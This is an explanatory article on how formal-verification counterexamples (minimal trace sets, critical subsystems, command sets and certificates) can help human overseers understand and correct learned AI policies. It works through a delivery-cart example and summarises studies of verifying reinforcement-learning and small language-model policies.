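# Counterexamples as explanations for human overseers of AI behaviour

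## Learned policies, properties and counterexamples

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that checks systems against precise requirements by proof or exhaustive search. In this field, a counterexample is evidence that a system breaks a requirement, and engineers have long used counterexamples from verification tools to debug software and communication protocols. The simplest counterexample is a list of the states that the system passes through in one failing run, ending in a state it should never reach.

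Researchers now apply these tools to AI systems that learn their behaviour. Nobody writes down the rules of such a system, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor interpretability among the well-known weaknesses of the neural networks that control learned robots. An overseer, the person who must judge whether the system is acceptable and decide what to change, therefore has to work largely from what the system does. A counterexample is a piece of behaviour that breaks a requirement. Anyone can check it against a mathematical description of the system, but whether it also explains anything is disputed.

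### Policies and Markov models

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of control software, chooses its action in each state. Engineers often obtain policies through reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and outputs an action. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained such a network to maintain three bridges over a 20-year period. At each time step, the network receives the condition of every bridge on a scale from 0 to 9. It then chooses to do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace the bridge in each case, within a shared budget that refills every four years.

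A verifier needs a model of all this, which in verification research means a mathematical description of the system and its environment, not a neural network. The usual model for an agent that acts under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probabilities of the possible next states. It does not specify which action the agent takes.

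The policy fills that gap. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a then leads to state s′. With the policy fixed, the system moves from s to s′ with probability

Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

and no choices remain. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. Gross's bridge policy always picks the same action in the same state, so only one term of the sum survives. COOL-MC, the tool in the paper's title, builds only the states that the trained policy can reach, which makes the chain much more manageable than the full decision process.

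### A delivery cart

A small invented example is easier to work with than three bridges. A delivery cart starts at a loading dock and has two routes to its goal, an aisle and a corridor. Its policy takes the aisle with probability 0.6 and the corridor with probability 0.4. What happens next depends on the route:

| Route | Crashes | Reaches the goal | Returns to the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
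| Corridor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

A crash or an arrival ends the trip. A cart that returns to the dock chooses again, with the same probabilities as before.

A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Since the only actions here are choices of route, the states alone identify a trace, such as dock, aisle, dock, corridor, goal. The probability of this trace is the product of its step probabilities, 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.068.

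### Properties

A property is a precise requirement on behaviour. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. (A run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever.) A safety property, such as "the cart never crashes", requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Any run that violates it does so at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can rule this out. "Every trip ends" is a liveness property because a cart that has gone back to the dock fifty times may still finish on the next attempt. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

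Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that a finite path to a bad state is enough to refute a safety property, while refuting a liveness property takes an infinite path that ends in a cycle. Engineers call this infinite path a lasso and write it as the path into the cycle plus one pass around it. For the property "every trip ends", the lasso alternates between dock and aisle for ever.

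If the two requirements are read strictly, the cart fails both, because it could crash and it could circle forever. This result isn't much use, because endless circling has probability zero (each further round trip multiplies the probability by 0.18) and almost no moving machine can be guaranteed never to crash. For systems that involve chance, engineers therefore often set a limit on a probability instead. The cart's probability of ever crashing must be at most 0.1, written P≤0.1(◇crash), where ◇ means "eventually". This requirement applies to the whole Markov chain, so no single run can satisfy or violate it.

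To check it, give each state an unknown that stands for the probability of eventually crashing from there. Ábrahám and colleagues set out the general recipe: the unknown is 1 in a bad state, 0 in a state from which no bad state is reachable, and everywhere else the average over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. For the cart, with d for the dock, a for the aisle and c for the corridor:

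d = 0.6a + 0.4c

a = 0.15 + 0.3d

c = 0.05

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives d = 0.11 + 0.18d. Each departure from the dock carries a 0.11 chance of a crash before the cart returns, and a 0.18 chance that the cart comes back and faces the same risk again. So 0.82d = 0.11, and

d = 0.11 / 0.82 ≈ 0.134.

The limit is 0.1, so the property fails.

The property fails for this policy. In the same warehouse, a cart that always took the corridor would crash with probability 0.05 and satisfy the property, while one that always took the aisle would crash with probability 0.15 / 0.7, or about 0.214. Gross ran the same kind of calculation by computer on the bridge policy and found a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over the 20 years, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0%. Gross made up the deterioration rates, so the 3.5% figure applies only to the model and not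 to any actual bridge.

### What a verifier returns

A model checker is a program that determines whether a model satisfies a property. If the property holds, the basic output is "yes". But model checkers are complicated, and users have found bugs in them. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends methods that add a certificate, which a separate program can check without relying on the model checker.

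For a limit on a probability, a certificate can be a list of numbers that satisfies certain inequalities. If the cart's limit were 0.15, which its policy meets, the certificate could assign 0.15 to the dock, 0.2 to the aisle and 0.05 to the corridor. A person can check by hand, in about a minute, that each number is at least as large as the right-hand side of that state's equation above (0.14, 0.195 and 0.05). This is enough to prove that the true crash probabilities are no larger than the listed numbers.

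If the property fails, the verifier can return a counterexample. For example, the trace "dock, aisle, crash" is a counterexample to "the cart never crashes". A witness is evidence that a property holds, so the same trace is a witness for the opposite statement, "a crash is possible".

That trace alone is not a counterexample to the limit of 0.1, because its probability is only 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Han, Katoen and Damman, in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, call a single trace of this kind an evidence, and define a counterexample to an upper limit as a set of evidences whose total probability exceeds the limit. Finding such a set takes a further algorithm, because the calculation that produced 0.134 doesn't provide one. Baier, Chau and their co-authors note that probabilistic model checking has no canonical form of explanation, since some researchers present sets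 of paths and others present parts of the model.

People have long expected counterexamples to explain violations, which concerns readers as much as algorithms. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) reports that Clarke and colleagues demanded in 2002 that a counterexample serve as an "explanation" of the violation and be simple and specific enough to identify bugs.

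### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce risk. Interventions range from correcting one output to retraining or redesigning the system. Overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry out the action. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, specify that overseers need to understand what the system is doing, what risks exist, and what effects their possible interventions would have.

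A counterexample may supply knowledge, but it can't give anyone the authority to stop a cart. An overseer may need that knowledge for three purposes.

One reason to examine a counterexample is to understand why a failure happened. The cart exceeds its limit because the aisle is three times as dangerous as the corridor, the policy favours the aisle, and each return to the dock exposes the cart to the same risk again. An overseer could not work out these causes from the number 0.134 alone.

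Another is to predict behaviour in new cases, such as what the cart will do when a pallet blocks the corridor or someone moves the dock. A list of past crashes may contain nothing relevant to these cases.

The third is to correct the policy or the specification, which is the set of properties the system is meant to satisfy. Perhaps the cart should use the corridor more. Or perhaps the policy is fine and the property is badly defined, because "crash" covers both a scraped shelf and an injured worker.

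An overseer can easily meet one of these needs without meeting the others. Someone who tries a few settings may discover that the corridor alone brings the crash probability down to 0.05, and so repair the policy without knowing what makes the aisle dangerous. A colleague who has watched the cart for a month may predict its choices well and still not know what to change.

Researchers who evaluate explanations of learned agents have encountered the same separation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that studies often ask people how well they think they understand, which mostly yields opinions. They prefer tests of prediction, in which participants must name the agent's next action, its goal, or a change in the situation that would make it act differently. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating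 RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, want to measure repair. An AI coding agent, standing in for a human developer, receives a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, and the score is how well the repaired agent performs. The paper proposes this design but has no results yet. Its planned faults show how varied correction can be. In one, a cooling controller trained on summer weather has to run in winter, and there is no bug in the code. In another, a traffic-light controller flips its signals to raise throughput per second while the queues grow, and the fault is in what its designers rewarded.

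Below, a study or experiment counts as evidence only for the need it measured. Feeling better informed after seeing a counterexample doesn't show that people can predict what the policy will do, and predicting it well doesn't show that they could fix it.

### Three views of what serves the overseer

Some researchers hold that a minimal counterexample, the smallest by some stated measure, is a sufficient explanation. Han and colleagues expect a succinct set of traces to make the cause of a violation easier to analyse. In related work, researchers look for a critical subsystem, a part of the model that breaks the limit by itself.

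Others think a counterexample needs a causal account. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) argues that model checking shows that a system violates its specification but gives only a rudimentary understanding of why. The engineer still has to trace the violation to its source by hand, using the model checker's output. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) calls this output "lengthy and cryptic" for people without training in formal methods.

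A third position favours red teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to elicit harmful or unwanted behaviour from an AI system. Red teaming tests the system itself and requires no mathematical model, but finding no failures doesn't show that none exist.

The minimal and causal views differ on whether failing traces already contain the reason for the failure. In the trace "dock, aisle, crash", for example, the cause could be the aisle or the policy's preference for it, and a reader may not be able to tell which without also seeing the trips that went well. The views also differ on how large a counterexample should be, since one that keeps only what is needed to exceed the limit may leave out what a person needs to understand it. Both require the reader to know which property the system broke, but an overseer may not know how to read a formula like P≤0.1(◇crash).

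The dispute over formal counterexamples and red teaming is about the probabilistic model that formal counterexamples require. A formal counterexample is only as good as the probabilities in that model, and for many AI systems nobody has specified any. How much that matters depends on whether the overseer wants to know what went wrong in the cases at hand or how often the system will fail in untested cases.

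## The view that a minimal counterexample is itself an explanation

People who use model checkers tend to value the counterexample more than the verdict. Ábrahám and colleagues cite an older judgement that counterexamples do more than any other feature to convince engineers that verification is worthwhile. They also describe how a failing trace from a model can become a test case for the real system, and how counterexamples can help with planning. A planner can use a model checker to try to prove that a set of jobs cannot finish within some number of steps, and a counterexample is a schedule that meets the limit.

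The argument for calling a minimal counterexample an explanation starts with how concrete it is. "Dock, aisle, crash" describes, in order, events that can happen. Anyone with the route table can confirm in a few seconds that each step is possible, without trusting the tool that found the trace. A tool can also remove anything not needed for the violation.

Suppose engineers rebuild the whole warehouse but leave every step of that trace possible. The cart can still crash, so any successful repair has to change something in the trace. *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about program code, where correcting the system requires changing at least one of the commands in the counterexample. A counterexample therefore limits where a repair can be, and a smaller one, besides being shorter, limits it further. For an overseer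 who wants to correct a policy, this provable limit is a kind of explanation.

How useful a minimal counterexample is as an explanation depends in practice on how tools find it and what they count when measuring its size.

### Single traces, loops and trees

For a safety property that doesn't mention probabilities, breadth-first search finds the shortest trace to a bad state. The model checker visits every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on, recording which state led to each new one. When it reaches a bad state, it follows these records back to the start to recover the trace. No shorter trace exists, because the search would have found it first.

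Bounded model checking reaches the same result by logic. The tool writes the question "can the system reach a bad state in exactly k steps?" as a formula:

init(v₀) ∧ trans(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ trans(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ bad(vₖ)

Here vᵢ stands for the state after i steps, init holds for the starting state, and trans holds for two states if the system can move from the first to the second. A solver looks for states that make the whole formula true. If there are none, the tool raises k by one and tries again. For the cart, the formula has no solution at k = 0 or k = 1. At k = 2 it has two, one through the aisle and one through the corridor, and the tool may return either.

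For a liveness property, many model checkers find the lasso (a path into a cycle) with two nested searches. The outer search reaches a candidate state, and the inner search looks for a path back to it on which the required event never happens. Both searches are depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before trying another, so the first trace they find can be needlessly long. Tools such as Spin therefore add a breadth-first mode for users who want the shortest trace.

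Some properties concern what a system could still do from a given state, and a single path can't always refute them. One example is the requirement "whichever route it has just taken, the cart can still return to the dock". The corridor violates this requirement, but a counterexample has to include the path into the corridor and both ways out, the crash and the goal, because the requirement would hold if the cart could return to the dock by either. The counterexample is therefore a tree with two branches. If a property alternates several times between "for every continuation" and "for some continuation", the tree can branch again at each level, and it then resembles a proof more than a story about one failure.

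### The most probable traces

No single trace exceeds the cart's probability limit of 0.1, so a counterexample needs more than one. Han and colleagues start with the most probable trace to a bad state, which they call the strongest evidence. They expect it to be informative because it contributes most to the violation.

Finding the most probable trace can be treated as a shortest-path problem. The length of a path is a sum, whereas the probability of a trace is a product. Logarithms turn products into sums, so Han and colleagues give each transition the length −log P, where P is its probability. More likely transitions are therefore shorter, and the shortest path is the most probable trace. With natural logarithms, the cart's step from dock to aisle has length 0.511 and the step from aisle to crash has length 1.897, for a total of 2.408. The trace through the corridor has length 3.912. Dijkstra's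 algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, finds the shortest one quickly even in large models.

To get a full counterexample, the tool asks for the second-shortest path, then the third, and stops when the probabilities add up to more than the limit. For the cart, the list begins like this:

| Rank | Trace | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock, aisle, crash | 0.09 | 0.09 |
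| 2 | dock, corridor, crash | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 3 | dock, aisle, dock, aisle, crash | 0.0162 | 0.1262 |
| 4 | dock, aisle, dock, corridor, crash | 0.0036 | 0.1298 |
| 5 | dock, aisle, dock, aisle, dock, aisle, crash | 0.0029 | 0.1327 |

The total passes 0.1 at the second trace, so the search stops there. No smaller set could pass 0.1, because adding the most likely traces first gives the highest total for any number of traces.

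Han and colleagues call a counterexample *minimal* if no other has fewer traces, and *smallest* if it also has the highest total probability among the minimal ones. In the cart example, ranks 1 and 2 together have probability 0.11. Ranks 1 and 3 have 0.1062, which also exceeds the limit, so this pair is minimal too, but neither trace involves the corridor. The corridor is sure to appear only if the counterexample must be the smallest, because the first pair has the higher probability.

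Nobody knows in advance how many traces a counterexample will need, so the algorithm must be able to stop after any number of traces and resume. Several existing algorithms can do this, but their running time grows with the number of traces, which can be exponential in the size of the model.

### Sets too large to read

The cart's set is tiny because the limit lies well below the true probability of 0.11/0.82, or about 0.134. With a limit of 0.13, the counterexample needs five traces, and with a limit of 0.134 it needs eight. If the requirement were that the probability stay strictly below its true value, only the complete, infinite set of crash traces would refute it. Han and colleagues prove that a finite counterexample always exists for an "at most" limit, but it can still be enormous.

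Their main example is a protocol for choosing a leader. Several processes in a ring each draw a random number, and the process with the highest unique number becomes the leader. If no process has a unique number, they all draw again. The counterexample has to show that the probability of electing a leader exceeds a limit. With four processes and two numbers to draw from, 8 of the 16 possible draws produce no leader. The paper's formula then gives 8 traces that end in the first round, 64 that end in the second and more than two million that end in the seventh, which a counterexample has to reach if the limit is 0.99. All of these traces follow the same pattern with different numbers. Han and colleagues worry about running out of memory, but they think the bigger problem is that users will find such a counterexample incomprehensible.

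They propose to write the set as a regular expression, a compact notation in which a star means "any number of times, including none" and a vertical bar means "or". Every way in which the cart can crash fits on one line:

dock (aisle dock)\* (aisle crash | corridor crash)

The expression gives the probability of the whole set. A repeated part with probability q contributes a factor of 1/(1 − q), so the probability is (0.09 + 0.02)/(1 − 0.18), or about 0.134 again. The shorter expression "dock (aisle dock)\* aisle crash" has probability 0.09/0.82, or about 0.110, which is already over the limit.

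This works very well on some protocols. If the tool first merges states that behave identically, the counterexample for the leader election shrinks to six symbols for any number of processes, which amounts to "fail any number of times, then succeed". Han and colleagues also tried the Crowds protocol, which hides who sent a message by passing it at random among a group of users. In a small instance with two honest members and one dishonest one, the expression reduces to a single line from which a reader can learn the attack. The dishonest member observes the sender twice, with any number of honest deliveries before and between. The expression's value is 0.274, the same as the model checker's result.

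If the algorithm eliminates states in a poor order, the expression it produces is longer and less intuitive. No efficient algorithm can find the shortest expression or even approximate its length. Without the merging step, the expression for the leader election still lists every possible draw.

### Critical subsystems

Another approach returns part of the model, called a critical subsystem, instead of a list of traces. The subsystem contains the starting state and some of the other states. Transitions between these states keep their original probabilities, and runs that leave the subsystem no longer count. The subsystem is critical if the probability of reaching a bad state inside it still exceeds the limit. Ábrahám and colleagues call it minimal if no critical subsystem has fewer states.

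In the cart example, deleting the goal and the corridor leaves the dock, the aisle and the crash. From the dock, the cart enters the aisle and crashes with probability 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or enters the aisle and returns to the dock with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The crash probability inside this subsystem is therefore 0.09/0.82, or about 0.110, so these three states are enough for a counterexample. The other three-state candidate, which has the corridor in place of the aisle, has a crash probability of only 0.02.

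The subsystem exceeds the limit with one route because it includes the loop. A set of traces needs another trace for each extra trip round the loop, whereas a subsystem that contains the dock and the aisle already includes all the round trips.

A model with 30 optional states has about a billion subsets, so tools don't try them one by one. They hand the problem to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program, which asks for the smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each state s gets two variables. The first, xₛ, is 1 if the subsystem keeps the state and 0 if not. The second, pₛ, stands for the probability of reaching a bad state from s inside the subsystem. With d, a, c and k for dock, aisle, corridor and crash, the cart's program is:

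minimise x_d + x_a + x_c + x_k − ½ p_d

subject to

p_k = x_k

p_d ≤ x_d, p_a ≤ x_a, p_c ≤ x_c

p_d ≤ 0.6 p_a + 0.4 p_c

p_a ≤ 0.15 p_k + 0.3 p_d

p_c ≤ 0.05 p_k

p_d > 0.1

The first constraint gives the crash state probability 1 if the subsystem keeps it. The second forces the probability of every deleted state to 0. The next three are the cart's equations from the previous section, with "at most" in place of "equals", so the solver can set a probability too low but never too high. The last constraint makes the subsystem critical.

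The solver minimises the number of states minus half the crash probability. The subtracted term is at most one half, so it only breaks ties: among the subsystems with the fewest states, the solver picks the one with the highest crash probability. For the cart, it keeps d, a and k and sets p_d to about 0.110.

If the policy is not fixed, the program must also choose an action in each state, because the policy with the highest failure probability may not have the smallest critical subsystem. If the chosen actions make two states lead only to each other, the constraints allow both to have a failure probability of 1, even though no run from either ever fails. Wimmer and colleagues rule this out with extra variables that must increase along a path out of the loop.

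Solving these programs can take a very long time. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proved in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that deciding whether a subsystem of a given size exists is NP-complete, even in Markov chains without loops. A proposed subsystem is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case. Their proof starts from the problem of finding k people in a network who all know one another, and builds a Markov chain in which a small subsystem gets over the limit only if such a group exists. In tree-shaped chains, by contrast, a minimal subsystem can be found quickly.

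Many tools find a small subsystem without guaranteeing that it is minimal. COMICS offers two such searches. Its global search adds the states of the most probable traces one trace at a time, with all the transitions between them, until the subsystem becomes critical. In the cart example, it would stop after the first trace, because adding that trace's states also adds the transition from the aisle back to the dock. The local search extends the current subsystem with the most probable paths that leave it and return. In some of the benchmarks that Ábrahám and colleagues report, the local search produced subsystems only about 10% larger than the minimum, in much less time. They also note that exact solvers often find a minimal subsystem within seconds and spend the rest of the time proving that nothing smaller exists. A user who doesn't need the proof can stop the solver early.

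### Commands instead of states

Engineers usually write a model as a short program, and the model checker works out the states from it. A counterexample made of thousands of states therefore describes the model in terms its reader never used. Wimmer and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of program commands that breaks the limit by itself.

In the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, a command consists of a condition and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In simplified form, the cart needs three:

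at dock → 0.6: aisle + 0.4: corridor

at aisle → 0.15: crash + 0.55: goal + 0.3: dock

at corridor → 0.05: crash + 0.95: goal

The first two commands alone give a crash probability of about 0.110, so they form a smallest critical command set. A second pass removes outcomes that aren't needed for the violation, leaving three of the seven: dock to aisle, aisle to crash and aisle to dock.

The optimisation resembles the one for states, with a yes-or-no variable for each command, and is also NP-complete. Wimmer and colleagues ran it on standard PRISM benchmarks with a ten-minute limit. The times below are for the best of several sets of extra constraints that help the solver.

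| Benchmark | States in model | States in smallest subsystem | Commands in model | Commands in counterexample | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin (coin2-1) | 144 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 69 |
| Ethernet (csma2-2) | 1,038 | 540 | 34 | 32 | 4 |
| FireWire (fw01) | 1,743 | 412 | 68 | 28 | 29 |
| FireWire, longer delay (fw10) | 17,190 | 412* | 68 | 28 | 391 |
| Wireless LAN, two collisions (wlan0-2) | 6,063 | 121 | 70 | 33* | over 600 |
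| Wireless LAN, one collision (wlan3-1) | 96,419 | 7 | 78 | 8 | 2 |

\* The best that the solver found, without a proof that it is minimal.

The number of states in a model is a poor guide to the difficulty of the question. The largest model in the table has the smallest subsystem, but its question is easy because the event, a first collision, has probability 1. When Wimmer and colleagues asked about two collisions in almost the same model, the best answer grew to 121 states and 33 commands, and the solver ran out of time before it could prove the command set minimal.

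The two FireWire rows support using commands for counterexamples. The model grows tenfold between them, but the counterexample stays at 28 commands because the longer delay adds states without adding much to the program. Minimisation helps little when a violation needs nearly every command, as in the Ethernet row, where the smallest command set contains 32 of the 34. An engineer who receives that set learns almost nothing about where to look.

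Wimmer and colleagues also planted a bug to see whether a command set would point to it. In the shared-coin protocol, processes flip coins and move a shared counter up or down until it crosses a threshold. They biased the coins so that one side came up with probability 0.8, which raised the probability of the corresponding result from 0.5556 to 0.9999. With a limit of 0.5, the smallest critical command set omitted the command that moves the counter up. They take this as a hint that the fault lies in the coin flip. The hint is fair, but the biased command doesn't stand out in the set, so a reader has to notice which command is missing and work out why. The result's probability also exceeds 0.5 with fair coins, so a careful reader would want to compare the command set for that case before drawing conclusions.

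For learned policies, commands help explain only the environment, which is described by a program, because a neural network has no commands. The benchmarks measure only states, commands and seconds, so user studies are needed to find out whether people understand the smaller versions better.

### Certificates that contain a subsystem

The claim that anyone can check a counterexample holds for traces, which a person can check by multiplying a few numbers. Checking a subsystem requires computing the failure probability inside it, which Funke and colleagues point out is as hard as the original verification problem. A subsystem on its own is therefore useful for diagnosing a failure but is a poor certificate.

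Their remedy uses Farkas' lemma, a nineteenth-century style of result about linear inequalities: either a system of inequalities has a solution, or there is a short list of numbers which proves that it has none. Applied to Markov chains, it yields lists of numbers that prove a probability to be above or below a limit. The previous section gave a list of this kind for a limit that the cart meets. For the limit of 0.1 that it breaks, one certificate is

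dock 0.105, aisle 0.18, corridor 0.

Each number must be no larger than the right-hand side of that state's equation. For the dock, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.108, which is at least 0.105. For the aisle, it is 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.105 = 0.1815, which is at least 0.18. For the corridor, it is 0.05, which is at least 0. Since every trip ends with probability 1, these checks prove that each number is a lower bound on the true crash probability, and the dock's 0.105 is above the limit.

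Because the corridor's number is zero, the proof still works if all we know about the corridor is that its crash probability isn't negative, so the corridor can be left out. Funke and colleagues prove that the states with positive numbers in such a certificate always form a critical subsystem, and that every critical subsystem has a matching certificate. Finding the smallest subsystem therefore means finding the certificate with the most zeros.

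This also suggests a quick approximate method. A linear program without whole-number variables finds a certificate whose entries have the smallest possible sum. A second program then weights each state's entry in inverse proportion to its previous value, which pushes small entries to zero. Funke and colleagues found that reweighting once often helped and that further rounds changed little. Members of the same group later built SWITSS, a tool that returns small subsystems with their certificates.

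They compared the method with COMICS on a version of Crowds and on a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states. The method's running time didn't depend on the limit, while COMICS slowed down as the limit rose. On the file-transfer protocol, one COMICS search reported errors at higher limits and the other ran out of memory at the highest. The exact programs hit the 30-minute timeout on almost every instance, so for models of this size a "minimal" counterexample is usually the smallest one that a heuristic found.

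The results give a reason not to read too much into such a subsystem. The new method sometimes returned fewer states when the limit was higher. A true minimum can't behave like this, because any subsystem that breaks the higher limit also breaks the lower one. The method also has two mathematically valid versions, which can return subsystems of different sizes for the same violation. One did better on Crowds and the other on the file transfer.

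### Minimal by which measure?

Even with exact algorithms, the cart has several correct minimal counterexamples:

| What the tool minimises | Counterexample | Crash probability | Routes in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traces, highest total on a tie | dock, aisle, crash; dock, corridor, crash | 0.11 | Aisle and corridor |
| Number of traces, no tie-break | The pair above, or dock, aisle, crash; dock, aisle, dock, aisle, crash | 0.11 or 0.1062 | Either both or the aisle only |
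| Number of states | dock, aisle and crash, with the loop | 0.110 | Aisle only |
| Number of commands | The commands for dock and aisle | 0.110 | Aisle only |

Ábrahám and colleagues state that, in general, a smallest critical subsystem need not correspond to a smallest set of traces. The choice between them matters to an overseer who acts on the tool's output. Someone who reads the two traces in the first row might decide to make the corridor perfectly safe. That repair changes one of the listed traces, as every repair must, but it only lowers the crash probability from 0.134 to 0.110, and the cart still fails.

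The state-minimal subsystem guides this overseer better because it directs attention to the aisle, but it can mislead in another way. Suppose that engineers add mirrors in the aisle and lower its crash probability from 0.15 to 0.13, with the difference going to safe arrivals. The crash probability inside the subsystem drops to about 0.095, so the subsystem is no longer a counterexample. But the cart's overall crash probability is still 0.12, because the corridor contributes the rest. To meet the limit by changing the aisle in this way, the engineers would have to lower its crash probability to about 0.103.

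So the guarantee from the start of this section holds in only one direction. A repair has to change something in every counterexample, but a change that removes one counterexample may leave others, so the overseer has to run the verifier again after each repair.

Which counterexample is minimal depends on the limit as much as on the measure. If the limit is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the three-state subsystem falls just short of it, and the smallest critical subsystem has to include the corridor, even though the cart, its policy and its warehouse are the same.

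## Counterexamples for neural networks and learned policies

The whole delivery cart example, with its two routes, handful of probabilities and two-number policy, fits on a page. People can't read a neural network with more than 100,000 weights in the same way, and no weight is a command that a tool could put into a counterexample. But a network is easy to run. Tools can compute its action in one state after another, analyse its arithmetic, or run it in a simulator until a failure occurs.

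### Asking the policy in every reachable state

COOL-MC needs a trained policy, a property, and a model of the environment in the PRISM language. It gives the policy the starting state and gets back an action. The environment model lists the states that can follow this action, with their probabilities, and COOL-MC adds them to a new model. It repeats the query for each added state and stops when no new states appear. This new model is the *induced* Markov chain. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability specified in the property. COOL-MC only queries the policy for actions, so the policy network can have any architecture.

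In a 2026 study, Gross applied this method to a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Ordering too many wastes donations because platelets expire within about five days, and ordering too few endangers patients. Each state includes the day of the week, the number of units in stock with each of five remaining shelf lives, the order on its way, and whether an order or the day's demand comes next. The policy can order up to 30 units on weekdays and none at weekends. Gross trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and penalised a shortage five times as heavily as an expired unit.

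| Model | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision process | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 |
| Induced chain, for empty shelves | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Induced chain, for full shelves | 5,115 | 40,770 |

The induced chains have about 0.3% of the full model's states, because most combinations of stock and orders never occur under this policy. Within 200 steps (100 days), the shelves run empty with probability 0.029 and fill completely with probability 0.0105. The policy therefore meets the study's example limit of 5% on stockouts but would break a 1% limit. Under the best possible policy, the probability of a stockout would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so nearly all of the risk comes from this policy rather than from unlucky demand.

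An overseer can learn more by running further queries in the model checker. Gross checked how likely the stock is to stay at five units or more until it runs out, and found a probability of 0.015. About half of all stockouts therefore come without a low-stock reading beforehand. Gross concludes that the other half give a human operator advance notice, which is a little too hopeful, because this half also includes runs in which the stock dipped below five units weeks earlier, recovered, and then collapsed in a day.

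The definition of a stockout needs similar care. The model delivers each order overnight, before it records the next morning's stock. If the blood bank uses up its platelets on a Tuesday and a delivery arrives that night, the model doesn't count a stockout, even though some patients may have gone without.

Gross also altered the policy and checked it again. Cutting the network's input for the freshest stock raised the stockout probability by more than 1,000%, to about a third. Replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 affected 11.8% of the reachable states but lowered the stockout probability only from 0.029 to 0.0287.

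An overseer can learn a good deal about the policy from these results, but COOL-MC's algorithm returns only a verdict and a probability, not a counterexample in the form of a critical subsystem. Another tool, such as the one described in *SWITSS* (2020), could compute a critical subsystem, because the induced chain is an ordinary Markov chain. The states would first need a step counter to encode the 200-step limit, which could make the chain up to 200 times larger.

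*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) computes minimal subsystems for a learning agent. When several are equally small, the method favours those that contain the actions the agent is most likely to choose. The subsystems guide further training, and no person has to read them.

COOL-MC's more recent feedback still does not identify the states that cause a violation. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has a language model write the weights of small policy networks. If a network violates the property, the language model receives the computed probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states, and one simulated episode. The language model then has to use the environment's code to find the states that cause the violation, as would a human overseer given the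 same feedback.

When the model is tiny, people can look at the whole state graph. Gross and three co-authors did this in 2022 with Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice to reach a frisbee. Each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to either side. They coloured each square by the probability of reaching the frisbee from there. The trained policy falls into the water with probability 0.18, always from the same square, where it chooses to move left into a hole.

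No other choice is safer than trying to move left, though it looks like a blunder. The square has holes on its left and right. If the agent tries to move left, it falls in a third of the time and otherwise slips up or down onto solid ice. If it tried to move up or down, it would slip into one of the holes two times out of three. Someone who saw only the failing trace would probably want to change the policy's correct decision.

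### Language models as policies

The same method works for anything that maps a state to an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb used it on language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025). Their tool writes each state into a prompt that describes the task and asks for an action. A parser reads the action from the reply and can use a default action if the reply makes no sense. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

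"Memoryless" means that the choice depends only on the current state. Each prompt leaves out how the agent reached that state, so the method doesn't cover an assistant that keeps a history of its conversation or its earlier actions.

The researchers tested five open-weight models, all small enough to run on their own machine. On Frozen Lake, four of them fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the policy from reinforcement learning. The fifth, a version of Mistral, had a probability of 0 because its policy reaches only four states. The shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven squares, so this policy can never get there, but an overseer who saw only the probabilities would rank it first.

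In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. These figures are weak evidence about larger models. A year later, in Gross's experiments on similar tasks, two much stronger language models wrote the weights of networks that reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs. The time it takes to query a model is a more lasting problem. One small reasoning model took more than four hours to answer for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

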